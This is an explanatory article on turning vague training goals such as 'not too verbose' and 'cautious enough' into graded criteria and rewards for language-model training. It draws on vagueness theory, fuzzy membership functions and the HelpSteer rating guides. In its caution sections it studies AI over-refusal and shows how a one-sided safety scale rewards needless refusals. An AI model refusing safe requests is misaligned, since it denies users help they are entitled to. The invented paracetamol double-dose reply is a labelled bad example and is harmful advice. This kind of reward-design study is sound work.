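# Turning vague behavioural goals into graded criteria for AI training

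## What makes a behavioural goal vague, and how such goals enter training

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. The companies that build these models state many of their training goals in ordinary words, such as that answers should be "not too verbose" or advice "cautious enough". Training works on numbers, so developers collect judgements of sample responses, from people or from another language model, and turn them into a score that training is designed to raise. How well this works depends a good deal on the kind of goal, and goals like these two are hard to turn into a score.

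"Too verbose" and "cautious enough" both have clear cases and borderline ones. If a user asks what temperature to roast a chicken at, a 20-word reply is not too verbose and a 900-word reply is, but sensible people will hesitate over a 120-word reply that adds a resting time and notes on thermometers and stuffing. If a user asks about taking ibuprofen after a few glasses of wine, a bare "yes, fine" is not cautious enough. A reply that covers the risk of stomach bleeding, who should avoid the combination and when to call a doctor surely is, while one that mentions only an upset stomach could go either way.

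A behavioural goal is vague when it has what philosophers call borderline cases, so that no exact point separates meeting the goal from missing it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes these as doubtful cases that produce competing verdicts, such as whether an elevator counts as a vehicle. People disagree with one another about that, and the same person gives different answers on different occasions. Ratings of verbosity are likely to vary in both ways. In *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*, Dubois, Esteva and colleagues propose a quick test for words that come in degrees, which is to put "very" in front. "Very verbose" and "very cautious" make sense, but "very written in French" does not, and raters rarely have trouble with a goal about the language of a reply.

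### Ambiguity, missing context and plain ignorance

Raters hesitate for other reasons too, and those reasons need different remedies.

An ambiguous instruction has several separate meanings. "Keep the dinner suggestions light" could be about calories or tone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts vagueness as a special form of ambiguity, since a vague word also allows many precise interpretations. Those interpretations are close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall", while the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The difference matters a lot in practice, because if half the raters grade calories and half grade tone, their average measures neither, so the developer has to pick a meaning and state it.

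Missing context is a gap in what the rater knows about the situation. For example, a rater can't judge whether a summary is short enough without knowing whether it is for a text message or a board meeting. Supplying the context removes most of the doubt, though some borderline cases usually remain.

Uncertainty about facts is also different from vagueness. A criterion, meaning one property on which somebody judges a response, can be precise even when a rater is unsure whether a response meets it. For example, "states the correct maximum daily dose" is precise, and a rater who hesitates over it doesn't know the dose and can settle the question by looking it up.

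A behavioural goal is vague when some cases remain unclear however much information a rater has. A rater can know the user, the purpose, every relevant fact and the exact word count, and still not know whether 120 words on roasting a chicken is too verbose. According to an older entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most borderline questions are open only relative to a particular means of settling them, but no inquiry can settle absolute borderline cases, such as the maximum height of a short man.

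Vague words can leave open which features count, as well as how much of a feature is enough. "Verbose" covers length, repetition, padding and going off topic, and two raters who agree on all four may still weigh them differently.

### An answer that grows one word at a time

The classic argument against sharp edges is the sorites, from the Greek *soros*, "heap". Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC whose version concerned grains of wheat, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). The same argument applies to a language model's answers. A twenty-word answer to the chicken question is not too verbose, and adding one word never makes an answer too verbose if it wasn't already. So a 21-word answer is not too verbose, nor is a 22-word answer, and after enough steps neither is an answer of two thousand words.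 The argument also works in reverse, starting from "two thousand words is too verbose" and reaching the absurd conclusion that twenty words is too verbose as well.

The argument requires three conditions: an ordering that affects whether the word applies (here, word counts), neighbouring cases that barely differ, and a clear yes at one end with a clear no at the other. Most behavioural goals meet all three. The French mathematician Émile Borel, quoted by MacTutor, asked whether anyone could claim that 325,647 grains of wheat do not form a pile but 325,648 do. A developer who writes "at most 150 words" makes the same kind of claim, that a 150-word response meets the goal but a 151-word response does not.

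One way to handle vagueness is to let the answer vary by degree between yes and no. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1964) provides the standard tool, a membership function, which gives every object a number from 0 to 1 as its grade of membership in a class. The nearer the grade is to 1, the more fully the object belongs. For an ordinary class, the function takes only the values 0 and 1. Zadeh's example was the class of numbers "much greater than 1", for which he suggested grades of 0 for the number 1, about 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a description precise "albeit subjective", and another person could indeed choose different grades.

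Here is an invented curve for "not too verbose" on the chicken question, with *n* for the number of words:

- f(n) = 1 when n is 60 or less
- f(n) = (260 − n) / 200 when n lies between 60 and 260
- f(n) = 0 when n is 260 or more

The 120-word reply gets a grade of 0.7. Within the sloping part, each extra word lowers the grade by 0.005. In the logic that theorists of degrees most often use, which goes back to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a statement "if P then Q" falls short of full truth by the amount that Q is less true than P. Each step of the sorites argument therefore has a truth of 0.995, which is why every step looks fine even though 200 of them lead from 1 to 0.

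The invented curve has corners at 60 and 260 words, and somebody could ask why full membership ends at word 60 and not at word 61. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the standing objections to degree theories, along with the demand to justify the particular numbers. Dubois and colleagues take a more modest view of the numbers, which is better for training. People mostly have an ordering (this reply is less verbose than that one) and two landmarks, "fully meets it" and "does not meet it at all". The membership function is a convenient way to represent these as numbers, and it holds only in its context. On this view, the difference between 0.3 and 0.9 is meaningful, but the difference between 0.70 and 0.71 is not.

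### What a grade of 0.7 could mean

A grade is a number from 0 to 1 that records a judgement of how far a response meets a criterion. People can mean three different things by a grade of 0.7, and each meaning requires asking raters a different question.

A grade can be a degree of truth, so that "this reply is not too verbose" is 0.7 true. Zadeh notes in a footnote that reading grades as truth values gives a logic with a continuum of truth values. If the developer wants this kind of grade, the question for a rater is how far the reply meets the criterion, on a scale with anchors, which are written descriptions or examples that define points on the scale. One careful rater can supply the grade. Additional raters help check that person's standards and average out mistakes.

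It can also be a share of people, such as the 70 percent who would say yes. This idea goes back to a 1907 essay by Borel, who thought questions about heaps "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer", in the translation quoted by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In his model, each person has their own threshold, and the thresholds follow the bell curve that scientists use for measurement errors. The encyclopedia's example is "tall", with thresholds centred on 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. About 16 percent of people would then call a man of 175 cm tall, half would call a man of 180 cm tall, and about 84 percent would call a man of 185 cm tall. The share rises with height in a smooth S-shaped curve.

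Under this reading, the developer asks many people a yes-or-no question, and the grade is the proportion who answer yes. One rater is not enough to estimate that proportion, and even ten give only a rough estimate. If the true share is 0.7, the standard error with ten people is about 0.14. Dubois and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to ask each person where the line falls ("how many words before this gets too long?") and then count how many lines lie beyond the reply. The two methods agree as long as each person's yes-or-no answers match the line they drew.

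The share of people who say a statement is true does not measure its degree of truth. *Borel on the Heap*, a study of the 1907 essay, quotes the logician Petr Hájek on this point. Suppose people are asked whether the Sagrada Família is beautiful, can answer only "yes" or "no", and 70 percent say yes. It does not follow that "the Sagrada Família is beautiful" is 0.7 true, because the question forced them to treat "beautiful" as two-valued. The same problem arises when people rate responses. Suppose every rater finds a reply a bit long but acceptable, a 0.6 on the scale. If they can answer only yes or no, they all say yes, and the share is 1.0. The share measures how much raters disagree with each other, not how lukewarm each of them is.

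The third possibility is that a grade expresses uncertainty about a hidden boundary. Some philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. On their view, usage fixes the boundary, but no one can know the whole pattern of usage or how it determines the boundary. A grade of 0.7 then means 70 percent confidence that the reply meets the criterion. Raters would be asked how sure they are that it does, and Dubois and colleagues mention betting rates as one way to express the answer.

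Most people find this view odd, as even its supporters admit. *What makes it a heap?* attributes much of the resistance to a belief that anyone who knew all the precise scientific facts could work out the vague ones from them. The view also affects how to interpret the data. If there is one hidden fact and raters make independent errors about it, adding raters should move their pooled confidence towards 0 or 1, at least until it reaches the limit of what people can know. If 0.7 is instead a degree of truth or a share of people, adding raters only makes the 0.7 steadier.

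Developers do not have to settle the philosophy, but they do have to choose whether graders report how far a response meets the goal or how sure they are that it does. A form that mixes the two will produce numbers with no clear meaning. Dubois and colleagues describe this confusion between degrees of truth and degrees of uncertainty as typical of the whole literature. For most training purposes "how far" is the natural choice, since the developer wants responses to improve by degrees. Which answer format measures this best is a separate question.

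### Why a word limit does not do the job

A single cap on length works poorly because the right length depends on the question. "In what year did people first land on the moon?" needs one short sentence, while a request to compare two mortgage contracts may need 600 words. A 150-word cap would allow a padded 140-word answer to the first and reject a useful 600-word answer to the second. Separate caps for different kinds of question help a little, but somebody still has to decide which kind a question belongs to and how long its answer should be, and that decision is also vague.

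People seem to handle this trade-off sensibly when they give instructions to each other. In *Adaptive use of vagueness to coordinate joint action*, Yu and Thompson had forty participants plan a small scavenger hunt on a grid, supposedly with a partner. For each grid, they could send an exact rule (I take the item closest to me, you take the other) or a vague one (we each take an item that's "reasonably close"). Participants overwhelmingly chose the exact rule when it divided the work well. When it divided the work badly, they were much more likely to send the vague rule and rely on the partner to see what made sense. On some grids where the vague rule could reasonably mean two things, many went back to the exact rule, perhaps because even an imperfect rule prevents a mix-up. The experiment involved no AI, so it is only an analogy, but it suggests that a vague goal is useful when cases vary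 a lot and whoever interprets the goal can be relied on to do it well.

Some limits are exact. If a reply has to fit a 160-character text field, 161 characters is too many, and scoring it by how far it exceeds the limit would be pointless.

### Could there be an exact definition?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers now think people cannot do without vague words and logic has to cope with them. Earlier, Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, founders of modern logic, saw the vagueness of everyday language as a defect that an ideal language would lack, and W. V. Quine later argued that it was worth giving up vague terms to keep the simplicity of classical logic. On that older view, a goal such as "not too verbose" might only look vague because nobody has worked hard enough on defining it.

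The forum post *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* applies the dispute to AI, with "cooperation" as its main example. Its author, who claims only low confidence, argues that people first used the word for some practice in one situation, then extended it to similar practices elsewhere, until it covered a messy cluster. A formula that captured the cluster would need to be at least as complicated as the process that produced it, so any short definition will fail in some settings. The author advises defining the concept locally, checking each new setting before using the definition there, and expecting to need a different one.

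One commenter objects that it is hard to prove that no definition exists, and offers a short one that is at least useful, which is that cooperation means playing equilibria that leave everyone better off. Another thinks it is a mistake to search for a definition of the fuzzy concept. Mathematicians replaced their loose ideas of "function" and "polyhedron" with related, precise concepts that worked better, rather than discovering what the loose ideas had really meant. A third replies that in psychology and society the precise replacements may simplify too much, sometimes with disastrous results.

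The two sides are closer than the post's title suggests. Its author accepts the point about precise neighbours, provided people remember that a neighbour is not the original concept. Training makes that condition harder to keep. Unlike a mathematician's definition of a polyhedron, a definition used as a training target rewards the model for every response that satisfies it, including responses that don't meet the original goal. The hidden-boundary view doesn't help developers here, because they can't write down a sharp boundary that no one can locate.

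### From an instruction to a reward

These judgements enter training through reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a request and produces a response. Training requires a number for that response, called the reward, and adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely.

Where does the reward come from? Raters, the people who judge responses, could score every one, but training gets through far too many. So developers often have raters judge a sample and then train a second model, the reward model, to predict what they would think of the rest. The most common kind of judgement is a pairwise comparison: the rater sees two responses to the same request, *a* and *b*, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a number *r*, and a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry links the numbers to the choices:

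P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, a lead of 2 about 0.88, and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. A reward model of this type can therefore rank replies by verbosity without containing any information about whether even the best of them is short enough. It lacks the two landmarks that a membership function needs.

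Developers can also replace the separate reward model with a judge, a language model that scores responses in place of a rater, often using a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. If the weights are 0.6 for accuracy, 0.2 for length and 0.2 for caution, and the judge's grades are 1, 0.7 and 0.4 respectively, the reward is 0.6 + 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.82.

At nearly every link between instruction and reward, somebody can replace a grade with a crisp decision, a yes-or-no verdict that comes from applying a cutoff (the grade at or above which a response counts as meeting the criterion). The links run in this order:

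1. The developer turns the instruction into a criterion. "Not too verbose" can stay as it is or become "at most 150 words", and then the decision is crisp before anyone has read a response.
2. A rater or a judge answers a question about a response. A scale lets the grade through. A yes-or-no form makes each rater apply a private cutoff, and a pairwise choice records which response won but not by how much.
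3. The developer pools the answers. If six raters in ten say yes, averaging gives 0.6 and a majority vote gives "yes".
4. The developer combines the criteria. A weighted sum can use grades directly, while a rule that a response must pass every criterion needs a cutoff on each.
5. The result becomes the reward. Training can receive 0.82, or it can receive 1 because 0.82 lies above some cutoff.
6. After training, somebody decides whether to release the model, or whether to show a user a particular response.

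The last step requires a yes or a no. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point about programs that sort images into two classes. Such a program produces a probability, and turning that into a label requires a threshold, which depends partly on what is at stake. A developer can't work out where to put the threshold from the meaning of "cautious enough", but might be able to by weighing the harm of releasing a reckless model against the loss from holding back a good one.

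## Writing the question that raters will grade

If a form's only question is "Is this response too verbose?", the rater has to decide four things: what counts as verbosity (the property), what length would be normal for this request (the context), whether a very short reply is good or bad (the direction), and how long a reply must be to earn a low grade (the anchors). Raters may decide these differently, and then their grades differ for reasons that have little to do with the response. The developer can make most of these decisions once and write them down. It helps to make them in this order, because each depends on the ones before it.

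### Working through verbosity

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes the rating guide for a data set of the same name, which NVIDIA released for training reward models. The data set has successors, but the guide still shows what a finished question looks like. About 1,000 people in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three people scoring each response.

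"Verbose" can describe several features of a response, so the developer has to decide which one raters will grade. Wang and colleagues chose length, and told raters that a response counts as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". Raters marked repetition in a separate tick-box under coherence, and irrelevant material in one under correctness. Two raters can therefore give the same verbosity score even if one hates padding and the other hardly notices it.

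The HelpSteer2 verbosity score is relative to what a user would expect in reply to the prompt, so two responses of the same length can get different scores. In one example from the guide, the prompt ends by asking whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The reply "No" gets a 0, while the eight-word reply "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets a 2, the middle of the scale. An eight-word reply about the plot of a long novel would presumably get a 0.

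Context also includes how much of the conversation raters should consider, since a user may have asked for short answers three messages ago. The HelpSteer2 instructions at first left this open for coherence, and it was one of the edge cases the team had to clarify. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a successor with more than 40,000 pairs of responses, included checking the reply against earlier turns in its definition of coherence. It also changed the standard for verbosity from what a user expects to the length expectations "set by the prompt". This helps because raters can reread the prompt but would have to guess what a user expects.

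The direction is the choice of which end of the scale is better. On the HelpSteer2 verbosity scale, neither end is. A 0 means as short as possible and a 4 means long, and neither is praise or blame. The anchors, slightly shortened, are:

- 0, succinct: as concise as the reply can be, with nothing beyond what the prompt asked for
- 1, pretty short: on the short side, though some words or details could still go
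- 2, average length: neither especially long nor especially short for what the prompt asks
- 3, moderately long: on the long side, but with room for more before it is fully detailed or rambling
- 4, verbose: particularly lengthy or wordy, or full of extra detail, given the request

A wrong answer can still get a 0, because correctness has a scale of its own.

### Where does "too verbose" begin?

HelpSteer2 raters place a response on a verbosity scale with five anchors. The goal "not too verbose" sets a limit, but the anchors don't specify where it lies, so somebody has to decide which points on the scale are acceptable.

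Another example in the guide shows why that judgement isn't obvious. A user asks for a list of things that prevent and treat eczema. One reply lists about twenty and scores 4 for verbosity, but still gets 3 out of 4 for helpfulness. The other blames eczema on a tainted body and soul, and scores 1 for both. For the question about religious comments, however, the shorter reply scores higher on helpfulness, by 4 to 3. Across the whole data set, verbosity and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

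The developer can supply the missing judgement by assigning a grade to each point on the scale. This is a membership function over the five scores rather than over word counts. An invented version might assign a grade of 1 to scores of 0, 1 and 2, 0.6 to a score of 3, and 0.1 to a score of 4. This needs no extra work from raters, but it treats all requests alike, so the eczema list would get 0.1 for a length that its user may well have wanted. The developer could instead ask raters a further question, such as how acceptable the length is for this user. That would account for the eczema case, but it takes more rating time and lets raters' personal taste affect the grade more.

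A plain negative weight is a cruder solution. To test their reward models on a benchmark, Wang and colleagues had to merge the five scores into one, so they searched for the weights that worked best. For the smaller of their two models, these included −0.4 for verbosity and 0.65 for helpfulness. A reply that drops from 4 to 0 on verbosity therefore gains 1.6, about as much as from two and a half extra points of helpfulness. That may be fine for ranking two finished replies, but it would be risky as a training reward, because under a linear penalty no reply is ever short enough. The model would be rewarded for every further cut unless the cut lowered the weighted total of the other four scores by more than it gained on verbosity.

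The guide for *HelpSteer3-Preference* avoids the problem by giving length almost no weight in the preference judgement. It has a 1-to-5 verbosity scale with nearly the same anchors, but the score should usually have no direct effect on which response raters prefer, since good responses can be short or long. Irrelevant detail lowers the clarity score, missing information lowers the correctness score, and length itself only breaks ties. Unlike the verbosity scale, the clarity scale runs from bad to good. A 4 out of 5 allows a small amount of repetition or irrelevant content, while a 2 describes constant repetition or mostly irrelevant content. If the developer's real complaint is padding, the clarity scale is closer to the goal than any measure of length.

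For the chicken question, an invented form that settles all four choices could ask: "This user wants to know what temperature to roast a chicken at. How free is the reply of material they don't need?" The anchors might be:

- 1: there is nothing to cut
- 0.5: a sentence or two could go, but the temperature is easy to find
- 0: the user has to hunt for the temperature

A reply that is too short to be useful would lose points on a separate criterion for completeness.

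### Caution has two ways to fail

Caution needs the same kind of split, and mistakes about it can do more damage. A model can comply with a request in a way that causes harm, or it can refuse a request it could have met safely, which researchers call "over-refusal".

Suppose a developer asks raters to place replies on one scale, from 0 for reckless to 1 for overcautious, with the ideal at 0.5. These invented grades are for the question about taking ibuprofen after a few glasses of wine:

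| Reply | One scale, ideal at 0.5 | Avoids harm | Avoids needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, fine" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Declines to discuss medicines | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains the bleeding risk, who should avoid the combination and when to call a doctor | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Declines to discuss ibuprofen, then suggests a double dose of paracetamol | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

The best reply and the worst one both score 0.5. The paracetamol reply withholds information the user could safely have had and also gives dangerous advice, and those two faults cancel out on a single scale. Separate criteria show both. Averaging scores across many replies can hide the same problem, because a model that refuses half of all harmless requests and complies with half of all dangerous ones can have a perfect mean.

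A scale that runs from "not cautious enough" to "cautious enough" is also flawed, because a flat refusal always gets full marks. Training on this scale alone would therefore encourage a model to refuse. The HelpSteer2 guide has a safety rating of this type. A response passes if it contains no harmful, illegal, profane or prejudiced content, so a refusal to discuss ibuprofen would pass. The HelpSteer3-Preference guide lets raters tick a box for "unwarranted refusal", but they skip every request for unsafe content and every request for medical, legal or financial advice, so they would never see the ibuprofen question. Those exclusions may be sensible for a general data set, but a developer who wants to train caution can't use either guide unchanged.

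In safety training, measuring only one behaviour can hide a problem with another. *STAR-S* (2026), which describes a way of training models to reason about written safety rules, plots the safety of several models under attack against their rate of over-refusal. Of two earlier methods, STAR-1 produced few needless refusals but poor safety, while RealSafe-R1 produced strong safety but many needless refusals. The paper also tests removing the general rules from the rule set. On one model, the safety score barely moved, from 93.56 to 92.92, while the over-refusal rate rose from 11.64 to 15.87. On a second model, safety went from 94.15 to 94.11 and over-refusal from 14.07 to 18.67. Judged by safety alone, the general rules would have seemed to have almost no effect.

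OpenAI had met the same trade-off earlier. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) compares two ways of teaching a model when to refuse, one using safety data from people and the other using explicit rules. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, summarise these rules as checks in which a language model judges whether a response complies with a specific policy, for example that a refusal should include a brief apology. The rules define acceptable caution by listing what a reply to a given kind of request should and shouldn't contain. Both approaches made the model much safer, but in an evaluation by people, the human data also raised over-refusals by almost 14 percent, while the rules hardly affected them. The model trained on rules also had the highest F1 score, an average that is low whenever either of its two parts is low. OpenAI's automatic measures of unsafe replies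 and over-refusals used the same kind of rules as the training, which could bias the results in the method's favour, but the rules also did better in the evaluation by people.

The comparison suggests that raters who mark unsafe replies need an equally clear instruction about refusals. It doesn't prove that people judge caution badly, because the human data and the rules differed in many ways besides who made the judgement.

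If the refusal criterion reads "Does the reply refuse?", it conflicts with the harm criterion on every dangerous request, because the right response to someone who wants to poison a neighbour is to refuse. A better question is "How much of the help that a reply could safely give does this one give?" A refusal to help the poisoner then gets full marks on both criteria, while a reply to the ibuprofen question that gives the main risk but leaves out who should avoid the combination gets a middling grade. The top helpfulness anchor in *HelpSteer3-Preference* similarly covers requests that a model can't or shouldn't fulfil, provided that the response offers useful context and reasons.

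Using two criteria gives the developer two grades. Combining those grades and testing for needless refusal after training are separate problems.

### Do people use the definitions?

Anchors are worth writing only if they change how people read the words. The most direct evidence comes from experiments outside AI with expressions such as "very likely". These are vague in the same way as "too verbose", and some organisations have officially defined them.

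The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used a table of such meanings for its 2007 report. "Very likely" meant a probability above 90 percent, "likely" above 66, "unlikely" below 33 and "very unlikely" below 10. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from the report, some of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the IPCC meant, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. One group saw only the words. Another saw the official table at the start and could reopen it with a click. Two more saw a range of numbers beside the word in each sentence.

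Putting numbers in the text reduced the share of best guesses that fell outside the official range from 53 percent to 41 percent. Access to the table helped only slightly. In the group with no guidance, 3 percent gave a range for "very likely" that lay wholly above 90 percent, compared with 6 percent in the group with the table. People also interpreted the extreme terms as closer to the middle than they should have. Their median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 percent without numbers in the text and 17 percent with them, when it should have been below 10 percent.

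Ten years later Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a larger version with 924 people. They used eight statements from American intelligence reports and the official meanings in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which has the advantage that its ranges don't overlap. They measured how well each person's range matched the official one by dividing the overlap between the two ranges by the total span they cover. If a person says 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20, the overlap is 10 points out of 19, a match of about 53 percent.

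| Where readers could find the official range | Average match |
|---|---|
| In brackets beside the word | 66% |
| In a box that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% |
| Nowhere | 32% |

The results in the middle rows are weak partly because many people never looked at the table or the box. Only 47 percent of those with the link ever clicked on it, and they did so for about two statements in eight. About 46 percent of those with the pop-up box reported using it. Among people who did look, the match rose to 44 percent for the table and 49 percent for the box, still well short of 66 percent.

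This evidence supports printing the anchors next to the scale on every item of a rating form, rather than in a guide that raters read on their first day. It applies only partly to raters, though. The participants were guessing what an author meant, and the brackets more or less gave them the answer. A rater has the harder task of applying a definition to a new piece of text. Even with the brackets in front of them, the participants gave ranges that matched the official ones by only two thirds on average. However, raters usually have training and someone checking their work, which the participants lacked.

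Wintle and colleagues found that people agreed less about the meaning of negative expressions of probability than positive ones. Best guesses for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, against about 13 for "likely" and "very likely". "Not too verbose" is also negative, so asking raters how well the length suits the user may produce more consistent grades, though these experiments tested only expressions of probability.

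In a separate part of the study, Wintle and colleagues derived official definitions that fit what most people already mean by each expression. They asked 809 people for the lowest, best and highest number they would attach to each one. They turned each answer into a triangular membership function that peaked at the best number, averaged the triangles for each expression, and put the border between neighbouring expressions where the two average curves crossed. A developer could do the same with word counts before writing the anchors for "pretty short" and "average length", so that raters don't have to work against their own sense of the words.

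Evidence from AI rating projects is thinner and harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement on verbosity rose from 0.34 at the start of the project to 0.54 after the team clarified the guidelines. But over the same period, the team also removed raters who often disagreed with the rest and, for responses with up to five ratings, kept only the three closest together. Both steps raise kappa regardless of the guidelines, so we don't know how much of the increase came from clearer wording.

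### Should concrete criteria replace vague ones?

Another approach is to break the vague word into pieces that are easier to judge, rather than define it better. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, have a language model write a separate rubric for every prompt before training starts. They want each criterion to be "atomic", meaning it covers one thing, and to overlap little with the others. A judge should be able to answer each one on its own with yes, partly or no. The criteria should also distinguish good responses from one another. A small program checks exact requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase.

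For the chicken question, a rubric might contain "gives an oven temperature", "gives the temperature in the first sentence", "repeats nothing" and "leaves out recipes for side dishes". Raters will rarely disagree about any of these. Because the rubric is written for a single prompt, it avoids the main weakness of a general word limit. When a response gets a low grade, the developer can see which item caused it.

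Wang and colleagues also argue for short yes-or-no principles in *RLBFF*, partly because people find it hard to tell a "very concise" response from a "concise" one. They had a language model extract principles such as "accuracy of information: yes" from raters' written comments on responses. They removed "helpfulness" because it is a verdict on the whole response.

Much of the case for splitting a broad judgement into narrower ones rests on argument, and the numbers from HelpSteer2 complicate it. In the project's first round, before the clean-up, raters agreed more about helpfulness (0.47), the broadest of the five properties, than about verbosity (0.34) or coherence (0.17). Narrower judgements don't produce agreement if they are still vague. "Clarity", for example, is narrower than "helpfulness" but has just as many borderline cases. The principles in *RLBFF* have the same problem, since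 more than half of the distinct ones are a single word, and the most common words in them are clarity, accuracy and relevance.

The agreement that Wang and colleagues get comes partly from discarding data. They dropped the 13.8 percent of principles that a response met only "partially", reasoning that nobody can tell whether "partially" means 10 percent or 90. Then they kept a principle only if every other rater of the same response had mentioned something close to it, which cut about 1.2 million principles to roughly 100,000. They openly accept this loss to avoid training on mistaken criteria. But when a goal is vague, the partial cases are the borderline ones, which developers most need graded. The second filter also removes any fault that only one rater in three notices, even if that rater is right.

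A list of concrete items can also miss what makes the whole response good or bad. A reply to the chicken question could give the temperature in its first sentence, repeat nothing, leave out side dishes, and then spend 400 words on oven types. It would pass every item and still be too verbose. The developer can add "leaves out oven types", but the next response will ramble about something else. Similarly, a reply can include every warning on a list meant to measure caution, but in a tone so casual that the user ignores them all.

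Weng and colleagues keep one vague criterion. Alongside the rubric, a judge scores every response from 0 to 10 for overall quality, because criteria scored one at a time can miss how the parts of a response work together. In their tests of ranking accuracy, this overall score had the same weight as the whole rubric. Their results fit the view that concrete items help most with concrete goals. They compared how well two language models judged responses unaided and with the full method. Of the six categories on the benchmark RewardBench v2, scores for precise instruction-following rose the most with both judges, from 34.4 to 53.8 with one and from 61.8 to 71.0 with the other. Safety scores rose the least, from 84.8 to 90.4 and from 90.5 to 92.2. The judges were already good at safety, which may explain some of that gap, and the program checks contributed to the improvement on instructions.

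For goals such as "not too verbose", it makes sense to use both concrete items and one well-anchored vague question on the same form. The items cover the faults the developer can already name, and the vague question covers the rest. When responses pass every item but raters still grade them low on the vague question, the developer can read those responses to find out what the list is missing.

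## Choosing how people give their answers

After writing the question, the developer must decide what kind of answer a rater can give. To judge the length of a reply about roasting a chicken, a rater could pick a number, tick yes or no, name the longest acceptable length or choose the better of two replies. These formats take very different amounts of work, and their answers can be used in different kinds of calculations.

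*Methods for the Construction of Membership Functions* (Sancho-Royo and Verdegay, 1999) describes six formats for collecting answers: direct rating, yes-or-no polling, interval estimation, reverse rating, drawing the curve and pairwise comparison. Interval estimation and curve drawing need a measurable quantity, such as a word count. Caution has no such quantity, so a developer who wants it graded has to use one of the other four formats.

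### Order, distance and a zero point

How a developer can use a grade of 0.7 depends on its scale type. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the grades matters. If three replies get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the developer could change the 0.7 to 0.3 without losing information. On an interval scale, the sizes of the gaps matter too. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, although the zero is a convention. A ratio scale also has a natural zero, as length does.

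This matters when anyone averages grades. Suppose one model's two replies both get 0.5, while another model's get 0.9 and 0.2. The second model has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.5. But if the grades are only ordinal, the 0.9 could just as well be 0.7, and then the first model has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.45. Training depends on averages like these, so the gaps between grades need to reflect how much the replies differ in quality.

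Between them, theorists have claimed every type of scale from ordinal upwards for membership functions. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) argue in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* that the type of scale depends on how the researcher collected the judgements.

### Rating one reply at a time

In direct rating, a rater sees one reply and answers a question such as "How well does 'not too verbose' describe this reply?" The rater might mark a point on a line from "not at all" to "very well", or choose a number from 0 to 10. Rating *n* replies takes *n* judgements, or 2*n* if the rater sees each reply twice. The form should leave out the reply's word count, because a rater who sees it may invent a word limit and apply that instead of reading the reply.

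Direct ratings typically go wrong when raters turn an impression into a number. One rater may keep to the middle of the scale while another uses the ends, so the same 0.7 can record different opinions. Written anchors reduce this problem but don't remove it. Direct ratings give a reliable order more easily than reliable gaps, and the developer can't detect meaningless gaps from the procedure itself, because a rater who gives three replies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 hasn't contradicted anything.

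Many forms replace the line with a few labelled options, as the five-point HelpSteer2 scale does. The labels need careful wording. Rapoport and colleagues tested how "very" and "rather" change people's understanding of phrases such as "likely". "Very" strengthened the phrase. For seven of the ten people whose results allowed a test, the effect fitted Zadeh's proposal that "very" raises each grade to a power. If the power is 2, something that is "likely" to degree 0.7 is "very likely" to degree 0.49. "Rather" had no consistent effect. It may weaken a phrase for some people and strengthen it for others, and Rapoport and colleagues advise against using it in practical systems. A label such as "rather verbose" could likewise mean different things to different people.

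Any exact grade raises the earlier question of what justifies that particular number. Some theorists gave each grade its own membership function, but those second-level grades need justifying too, as does every level after them. The psychologists instead treat each answer as a measurement that varies, an approach Rapoport and colleagues take from Norwich and Turksen. The developer asks the same rater about the same reply on several separate occasions and uses the mean as the grade. The spread of the answers shows how definite the rater's opinion is.

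Polling uses the simplest question: "Do you agree that this reply is not too verbose?" Each rater answers yes or no for each reply, so this also takes *n* judgements per person. The grade is the share of raters who say yes. Polling needs many raters because, as an earlier example showed, ten people give only a rough estimate of that share. If the true share is 0.7, it takes 84 people to reduce the standard error to 0.05.

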